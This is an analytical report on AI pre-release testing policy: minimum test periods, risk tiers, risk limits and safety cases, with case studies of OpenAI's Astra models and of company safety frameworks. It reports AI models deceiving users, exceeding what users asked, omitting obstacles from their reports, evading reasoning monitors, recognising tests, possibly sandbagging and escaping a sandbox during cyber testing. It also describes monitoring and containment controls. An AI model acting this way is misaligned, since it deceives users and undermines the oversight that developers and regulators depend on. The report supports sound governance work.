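
Under Wang's rule, changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, so a developer cannot file an early version and pass off a later one as the same model. This addresses a real difficulty with long test periods. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version is too different from the released one. In its later, fuller assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR calls the snapshot it had tested "Model 3 Early". Early access gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still fix them, but it cannot show that the final version is safe. Testing the final version is feasible, as METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

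The drawback is that repairs restart the test period. If a developer finds a flaw on the ninth day of a ten-day period and retrains the model to remove it, the weights change and the developer must wait another ten days. If the minimum were 90 days, developers would have a strong reason to leave minor flaws alone. Filing checkpoints continually helps a little, because several test periods can run at once. Wang also mentions starting the period from any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the deployed one, which would allow small repairs, but somebody would have to decide what counts as similar. A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the safeguards around them, so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would presumably have had the same fingerprint despite their different safeguards.

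In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident. Wang gives the example of a developer that has just trained a patched model that could counter a harmful model already causing damage. The legislature or standards body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. This exception is narrower than a general one for safety fixes, which a developer could claim for almost any update.

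The minimum test period, X, would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those that emerge when many agents work together, a task takes a long time, or a model retains memories between tasks. The first step is modest, since 10 calendar days is shorter than the 10 business days METR has recently had. Ninety days is longer than either of the recent gaps between versions of Claude Fable. Developers could still release as often, since several models can wait at once, but each would be about three months old before staff could use it. If developers rely on each model to help build the next, the delays would add up.

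Other proposed waiting periods are mainly meant to slow AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists speed limits separately from testing and auditing in his principles for legislation. His company, Anthropic, has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, reports that Amodei's suggested legal wait could be 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have the model throughout that time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge that limiting the share of computing power spent on capabilities research is about as good as such delays, or slightly better. Their comparison is about the pace of research, so it doesn't show how long testers need.

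*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. A test period that covers only public release leaves the developer free to work with an untested model inside the company, a gap Wang's version is meant to close.

### Small updates

The remaining objection is that a minimum test period would delay minor updates needlessly. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement for the dangers it examined, partly because it had already evaluated GPT-5. According to the compilation, METR received its first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and had preliminary findings ten days later. The evaluation took two weeks. A 20-business-day minimum would have roughly doubled that time and probably would not have changed the conclusion.

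Wang would exempt such models. The wait would apply to a model family only when one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait, and no model below a set capability level would be covered. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The EU code also allows lighter testing for sufficiently similar models, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough for a minor update. These exemptions remove much of the waste, but they again depend on a judgement that the developer can bias in its own favour. Outsiders can still check a comparison of capabilities more easily than a dollar estimate of catastrophic harm.

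Capability can still be a poor guide to which updates are harmless. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological tests, so Wang's rule might well have exempted it from the wait if Mythos 5.1 had already completed one. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

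## The case for risk tiers that decide how much testing follows

Risk tiers let a developer treat a small update differently from a large advance without estimating the danger of either in dollars. The developer screens each model quickly, places it in a tier, and then carries out the tests and safeguards that the rules require for that tier. Most institutions that deal with dangerous products use some version of this system. They have to justify only which tier a product belongs in, not whether the harm it could cause is closer to $10 million or $100 million. The rules also set a minimum of testing and safeguards for each tier, which a developer cannot reduce to save time.

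### Aircraft, factories and medical devices

Civil aviation has the most explicit risk tiers. Under DO-178C, the 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, engineers assign each piece of software a level from A to E based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a fixed number of objectives, such as tracing every requirement to a test.

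| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight extra work or inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

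Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but the tests at level A are more thorough. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. The level depends on how severe a failure would be, and the cost of delay doesn't affect it. A manufacturer that loses $1 million for each day it waits for a flight computer has to meet the same 71 objectives as one that loses nothing. Under the rule of lowest total expected loss, the manufacturer losing $1 million a day would test for less time.

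IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as factories and chemical plants, uses probability. Engineers consider how bad an accident would be, how often people are in the danger area and whether they could get out of the way, and choose one of four safety integrity levels. A system in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1, and fewer than one per 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years, at level 4. Nobody can count a program's failures before people use it, so for software the standard lists development and testing techniques and how strongly it recommends each at each level. The aim is to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, which is not necessarily where total cost is lowest.

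American law sorts medical devices into three classes, largely by how badly they could hurt a patient. A company that makes elastic bandages (class I) mostly has to register, label and manufacture them properly. For most class II devices, such as infusion pumps, the company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a replacement heart valve (class III), the company normally needs clinical trials, and it cannot avoid them by showing that it would earn more from an earlier launch.

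### What broad classes waste

The stopping formula suggests that giving every model in a tier the same amount of testing causes only modest waste. Consider a tier for models whose expected loss, if released untested, is between $3 million and $30 million, with k and c as before. Setting the optimal testing time for each model separately would give the mildest 8 days and the most dangerous 54. If every model gets 31 days instead, the total expected loss rises from $2.8 million to $3.7 million for the mildest model and from $7.4 million to $9.4 million for the most dangerous.

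The next tier up, from $30 million to $300 million, would waste at most about $2 million per model, the same as the tier below. That is a sixth of the lowest possible total for its most dangerous model. A cautious regulator might instead set each tier's testing period by its most dangerous model. Every developer in the lower tier would then test for 54 days, which would double the total for that tier's least dangerous model.

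So a handful of tiers, each covering a tenfold range, can come fairly close to Boehm's rule while requiring much less from the people who estimate risk. Putting a model in the wrong tier is a more serious mistake. Aviation engineers can assign a level before anyone writes the code because they know what the flight computer is for. A frontier model has no fixed purpose, so assigning it a tier has to begin with a test.

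### Starting with a cheap test

The most careful account of how to do this for AI came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. Under proportionality, a principle of EU law, anything a regulator demands must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies all three conditions to evaluations.

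An evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk to be worth running. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate to a specific route to harm and follow sound measurement practice. A test that every new model passes does not detect meaningful changes in ability, and neither does one so hard that no model makes progress on it.

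An evaluation is necessary if the regulator could not learn at least as much from a less burdensome one. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to its use. This condition rules out tests that are more burdensome than others but no more informative. It still leaves a range of tests, from crude ones that impose little burden to informative ones that impose a lot.

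Balancing means choosing from that range based on the latest estimate of the model's risk, the testers' confidence in that estimate, and the size of the company. Mougan and colleagues would also consider how much the company caused its own difficulties. For example, a developer that announces a launch date and then has only five days left for testing would presumably get little sympathy.

Their worked example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing sets of tests address this:

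- HonestCyberEval shows the model the segments of code that contain deliberately planted flaws. It is cheap to set up and run. Because the task is so much easier than a real attack, a model that clearly fails it is unlikely to succeed outside, while a pass is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions that security experts work in and covers more stages of an attack, so testers can see where a model gets stuck. They have to set up and coordinate several systems to run it.
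- CyberGym has the model find and exploit flaws from start to finish, across a larger and more varied collection. The larger number of cases makes the result more reliable statistically, and it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

A regulator could require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if a model shows signs of higher risk. The small update might fail HonestCyberEval, and its cyber testing would end there. The large advance would pass, and its developer would then have to run BountyBench and probably CyberGym. The same rule would therefore require much more testing for the large advance than for the small update.

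This resembles Boehm's advice to buy cheap information first, but a company following it stops when further testing costs more than it saves. Mougan and colleagues would continue until the evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate, and they think the precautionary principle, which also binds EU regulators, gives that aim considerable weight against the burden of testing. They do not say how confident evaluators must be. They list two open research problems: what minimum information an evaluation must provide, and how to tell when two evaluations are equally informative. For now, they leave the final choice to "a scientifically grounded normative judgment".

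The method also works only if a model that clearly fails a task lacks the ability being tested. A model that has the ability can still fail if the testers set the task up badly or if it underperforms on purpose.

### The EU code's lighter tests and similar models

The EU's code of practice takes the same tiered approach. Besides a full risk assessment, a company runs lighter-touch evaluations, often automated, at points it chooses in advance. These points can depend on elapsed time, computing power used in training, the stage of development or who has access. The lighter-touch evaluations do not have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, including the benchmark of 20 business days, but the company has to do more if the results are worrying.

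The code also offers relief for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk the company has already found acceptable. The company has to show three things for each risk:

- The new model introduces no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not matter for the risk.
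- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

A company that meets these conditions does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and it has less to report. These conditions are a better filter than capability alone. The third would have required Anthropic to consider Claude Opus 5.5's weaker refusals as well as its capability scores before exempting it.

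American medical device regulation shows how such relief can go wrong. In 2005 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR, an all-metal hip implant, without a clinical trial because it judged the implant equivalent to devices already on the market. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. When each device is compared only with an earlier one, small differences can add up until the newest has little in common with anything doctors tested thoroughly. The EU code limits this drift by requiring any newer reference model to have gone through the full assessment itself. But a company with a new version every ten or twelve weeks could still release several in a row by comparing each with the same ageing reference.

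### What triggers a new assessment at three companies

The leading companies adopted tiers before any law required them. Their safety frameworks list dangerous abilities, set thresholds for each one and attach safeguards to each threshold. The amount of testing often depends more on the clause that sets when the company has to assess a model at all. The first versions based this on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. A model trained with twice its predecessor's computing power and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

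| Company | Trigger in its first framework | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective compute more than doubles, or a major advance in methods | A release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Effective compute rises fourfold, or three months pass | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for a significantly more capable model (February 2026) |
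| Google DeepMind | Effective compute rises sixfold, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | The first public release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance (September 2025) |

The number was useful because a company could calculate it before running any dangerous-capability tests. But computing power is a poor guide to which abilities a model gains, and post-training can add a lot of ability with relatively little computing power. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold trigger for its comprehensive assessments and changed the second trigger to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Its current policy depends on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models together and explain why Anthropic considers it acceptable. Outsiders can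 easily check the calendar requirement, but Anthropic largely decides whether a new model is "significantly more capable". The February 2026 revision also dropped a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) most clearly describes what follows a trigger. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents used only internally if they are a substantial advance. An incremental update is covered only if its abilities increase unexpectedly. Each covered model goes through automated tests with thresholds that OpenAI sets beforehand. If the model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, can recommend no further action. Otherwise the group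 can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attackers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. A large advance would therefore get far more testing than an incremental update, but the framework doesn't set a number of days for either.

The framework has two levels. A High model could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. As in aviation, severity decides what the framework covers, and OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

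OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also adopts the EU code's lighter tests, which OpenAI may run when it updates a model or has reason to think the model's risk has changed. Every six months the company decides whether to revise the risk reports for its most capable models. It considers a revision unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. The second exception could apply quite often at the current pace of releases.

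An outsider would struggle to predict from these safety frameworks what a company will do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's came first with 34 per cent, Cohere's came last with 8, and the median was 18. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54. The scores cover written commitments, so a company that tests more than it promises would look worse than it is.

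Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, so a quick screen used to trigger further testing would probably cover only the familiar ones. Most companies also used phrases like "as appropriate" to keep discretion over the biggest steps, such as pausing development, and some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. An AI company can revise its own tiers, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot rewrite DO-178C when a new flight computer turns out to be harder to certify than it expected.

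### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI first had to use its top risk tier on 6 August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier model had reached a level above High in cybersecurity.

Under the written rule for this situation, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune (2026) described this as a commitment to pause to give the company time to work out further protections. OpenAI announced a narrower pause. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring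 every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

A halt to further development would more naturally mean stopping everything until the new standard existed, though one could argue that OpenAI satisfied the rule by setting that standard and stopping whatever fell short of it. OpenAI made a cautious judgement when it treated a possibly Critical model as Critical, and a less cautious one when it let some of the work continue.

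The risk tier was at most one cause of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was slowing down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, says the pause followed the break-in, in which Astra had no part. OpenAI had also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing the update as something it would do.

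Meanwhile, the evaluators made their tests more demanding in steps, much as Mougan and colleagues recommend. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, ran commands on the computer underneath, and separately gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI then designated the model Critical.

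OpenAI had been holding back a large training run for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August, four days before that announcement, and said the new safety and security requirements were now in place. The framework required protections during development, but OpenAI wrote the requirements that August and decided for itself when it had met them.

The decision to release Astra also combined measurement with judgement. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. In one set of attempts to persuade the models to do forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. These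 are large improvements, but the framework sets no figure that an outsider could use to judge whether 91.5 per cent is enough. The model's refusals are also only one of several layers of protection.

A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was "a certain number of weeks" late, partly because of the pause after Hugging Face and partly because the company took extra time over safety. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days. The limited release came 27 days after the first warning, close to the four weeks in the EU code, although no OpenAI rule had set that interval.

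On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). No capability threshold explains that decision. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably belonged to the same cyber tier as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier. The decision had some basis in the written framework, which lists the claims a company might make to show that a powerful model is safe, including that the model shows few signs of deception. But the framework sets no measurable limit on deception, and the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was largely a matter of judgement.

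Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI again rated the new Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The written rules require only strong enough security controls at that level. OpenAI went further and increased its monitoring and alignment checks, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

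GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it recognised more often that it was, or might be, under test. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The 2025 framework requires the safeguards for a model this capable to withstand any tendency of the model to undermine them. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

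## The case for a fixed limit on acceptable risk

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it published no figure that would let an outsider see why one passed and the other failed. A fixed risk limit would provide that figure. A regulator or the developer would set the limit in advance, and the developer would release a model only after showing that its residual risk was below the limit.

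A minimum test period fixes the number of days and leaves the remaining risk open. A limit does the reverse. In the stopping formula used earlier, the expected loss that remains after t days of testing is A·e^(−kt). If the limit on that loss is R, the developer may release the model after:

t = ln(A/R) / k

With k at 0.05 and a limit of $0.5 million, the small update (A = $3 million) needs 36 days of testing and the large advance (A = $100 million) needs 106, compared with 8 and 78 under the rule of lowest total expected loss. The limit raises the total expected loss for the two, including the cost of delay, from $12.6 million to $15.2 million. But the formula no longer includes the cost of delay, c, so a developer that loses more money by waiting cannot use that as a reason to release sooner.

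### Why a limit might be worth the price

A limit can determine whether to release a model, which the curve of total expected loss could not. When the tests were poor and k fell to 0.01, minimizing total expected loss meant releasing the model at once, with $10 million of expected loss outstanding. Under a limit of $0.5 million, the company would have to test for 300 days or find better tests. Faults that no test can find also affect the decision under a limit. If they carry an expected loss of $1 million, no amount of testing gets the model below the limit, and the company has to add another safeguard or withhold the model.

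A limit also stops a developer from setting its own gains against other people's losses. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack gets no share of the developer's revenue. Safeguards also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company minimising its own total loss would drop such monitoring if it cost more than the harm the company expected to pay for. Under a limit, it could drop the monitoring only if the risk stayed within that limit.

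Finally, a fixed limit would require the developer to show that a model's risk is within it. When Apollo Research ran short of time and gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could still release the model. Under a limit, a gap in the evidence would keep a model in testing unless the developer could fill it some other way. The limit would also be set before the release review, so reviewers would not be choosing the standard while applying it. In established risk management, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it estimates any risk, and then reduces the risk until it meets them.

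The drawback of a simple limit is that it ignores benefits to the public as well as profits. A model that would speed up vaccine research must meet the same risk limit as one that writes advertising copy.

### Limits in other industries

Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in their guidance as less than one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them.

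Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its limits in 2001. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if its yearly probability is above 1 in 5,000. The regulator considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million for any individual broadly acceptable. Between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Cost therefore counts, but only once the risk is below the upper limit, which partly answers the complaint about lost benefits.

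Sixteen AI companies promised something similar at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that, under the same commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. The companies could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or an estimate of risk, so none of them had to publish a probability.

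### What a safety case contains

A developer that has to prove its model's risk is below a limit could write a safety case, as nuclear operators and aircraft makers do. A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use, such as "staff can use this model for coding without it breaking into another company's computers". The developer then divides the claim into smaller ones that somebody can check, and gives evidence for each. The document also lists its assumptions and the events that would invalidate it.

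For the coding model, the argument might be that it rarely attempts a break-in, its sealed environment would contain most attempts, and monitors would catch most of the rest in time. Suppose tests show one attempt in 1,000 tasks, one escape in 100 attempts and one missed alarm in 10 escapes. Multiplying these gives one undetected break-in per million tasks, a rate far too low for the developer to have measured directly. The multiplication is valid only if the three failures are independent. They may well not be, since a model capable enough to escape the environment is probably also better at avoiding the monitors.

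*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore depends on somebody deciding what risk is unacceptable, and even a very thorough case can leave this vague. The quality of safety cases is another concern. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that work on safety cases for frontier AI has so far fallen short of the methods that established safety engineers use.

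### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover training instead of release. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details.

The safety documentation that OpenAI wants for each training run covers three layers of protection:

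- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools review the training data and adjust the graders that score the model's work. AI agents look for flawed training tasks on which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and repair them. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them.
- **Containment.** The company hardens both the sealed environments in which models work and the research systems that host them, and its testers keep trying to break out. It stores tamper-proof records of what its agents did in training, evaluation and internal use.
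- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

Once the training team has written its case, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check that it is sound. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

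After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to look for the cause by changing or rerunning parts of the training. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ends.

These rules put the burden of proof in the right place, and the individual vetoes make it harder for a majority under commercial pressure to overrule a worried colleague. But everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI, and the guidelines as reported set no level of risk at which they must use it. Even if the dissent report's risk estimate were ten times the training team's, the leaders would have no stated limit to compare with either figure.

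OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. At the time of publication, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

### How OpenAI decides that a risk is acceptable

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the closest thing the company has to a risk limit for release. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm (for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident) from developing, storing, using or deploying the company's most advanced models. OpenAI sorts these risks into cyber attacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model evading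 its developer's controls, or acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for every category except manipulation, where its methods are at an early stage. It then considers whether the safeguards are proportionate to the remaining risk, adds a safety margin and makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce it enough. If the risk is below those levels, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning.

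OpenAI's framework has the structure of a risk limit, including the rule against release, but it doesn't specify how probable a severe harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. The British regulator sets a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident of nearly the same size, 50 deaths. Because OpenAI's framework has no such frequency, two readers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it complies.

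### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, has suggested, as an example, capping the existential risk from each company at 1 per cent per month, as judged by outside assessors. Existential risk here means the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as a permanent loss of control over AI.

This cap is extremely permissive by the standards of other industries. A company that stayed at the cap for a year would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and three such companies together would have about a 30 per cent chance. The British limit for an accident with 50 deaths is more than 500 times stricter than the yearly figure for one company, for a far smaller loss. The cap makes sense only in comparison with what the AI Futures Project expects without it. In the project's worked example, developing the most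 powerful systems at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses that example to work out whether a regulator could keep such a promise. Gan combines a ceiling on monthly risk with a deadline, because a country that delays its leading companies for too long may lose its lead to a rival. The model covers development from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The deadline allows any milestone to arrive up to 12 months later than it would at full speed, so development can last at most 30 months.

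A laboratory in the model divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety, which includes testing. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 per cent. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger of every later model. The danger has two sources: operating a model of a given ability, which adds risk every month, and advancing to a stronger one, which adds risk with each gain in ability, however slowly it comes. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is:

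Monthly hazard = (hazard from operating + hazard from advancing) × e^(−S)

Gan set the risk ceiling at 4.92 per cent a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 per cent each, which is somewhat looser than the AI Futures Project's example.

Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months altogether, which fits within the 30-month deadline. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, and the regulator has to accept more risk or more delay.

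The 0.57 figure is optimistic, because a laboratory that devotes all its resources to safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore examined a policy of learning first, in which the laboratory works only on safety for 12 months and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth.

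| Policy | Productivity of safety research needed (1 = Gan's assumption) | Customers' share of computing power after the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy at all | At least 0.57 | – |
| Learn first, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | None until month 30 |
| Learn first, then return to the usual 5 per cent for safety | 1.08 | 82.5 per cent |

Putting all spare computing power into safety leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 75 per cent at full speed. This probably understates the improvement, since the 8 per cent is based on a research productivity of 0.69 and the 75 per cent on the full value of 1. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service, including all of it from the first two years. If research is as productive as Gan assumed, 7.5 months of learning would be enough under the cheapest version, and customers would lose only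 4.1 per cent over five years.

Gan's results also show that a monthly ceiling is a poor guide to total risk. Three companies that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would run about a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The learning-first policy does much better because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. A year's pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety and the usual safety share afterwards, would cut the total risk to 15 per cent but still break the ceiling. A regulator that cares about total risk should probably limit it directly, or at least take into account how many months the risk lasts.

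The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the year of delay are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from another of the project's judgements, that a regime of safety cases would cut the risk to about 40 per cent, and had to assume that this regime works like a 12-month pause. Gan also assumed that what researchers learn from early systems still protects against later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the learning-first policy needs more productive research than Gan assumed. The model's useful result is that a regulator can promise both a limit and a deadline only if it has evidence that safety work reduces risk fast enough.

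### The trouble with measuring the risk

Most of the other rules Gan compared require a regulator to observe how companies use computing power, which is difficult but possible. To enforce a risk ceiling, assessors have to know how large the risk is. Gan cites forecasts of catastrophe ranging from 75 per cent down to medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. These forecasts cover different events and periods, but people who disagree that much about the overall risk are unlikely to agree on whether one company's risk this month is 0.5 per cent or 2 per cent. Testing cannot easily settle the disagreement, because a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million per trial will almost certainly not show up in a few thousand trials. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes often give a very broad plausible range, but a regulator needs a clear line.

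If risk isn't measured, a limit on it may not constrain developers, because a developer can write that residual risk is "within acceptable levels" and nobody can show otherwise. A numerical limit could make this worse, since an estimate of 0.8 per cent sounds like a finding when it may be a guess that someone adjusted until it fell below a limit of 1 per cent.

Supporters can reply that regulators rarely measure such risks directly. Aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion, but for software they rely on the objectives in DO-178C. For AI, the equivalent would be a conservative proxy, such as a ban on releasing any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing, unless its developer has demonstrated particular safeguards. Raman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". OpenAI already assumes that a model may be more capable than one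 round of testing shows, and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring, because decades of flights have shown that software built to the DO-178C objectives seldom causes crashes, while no AI safeguard against a catastrophe has a similar record.

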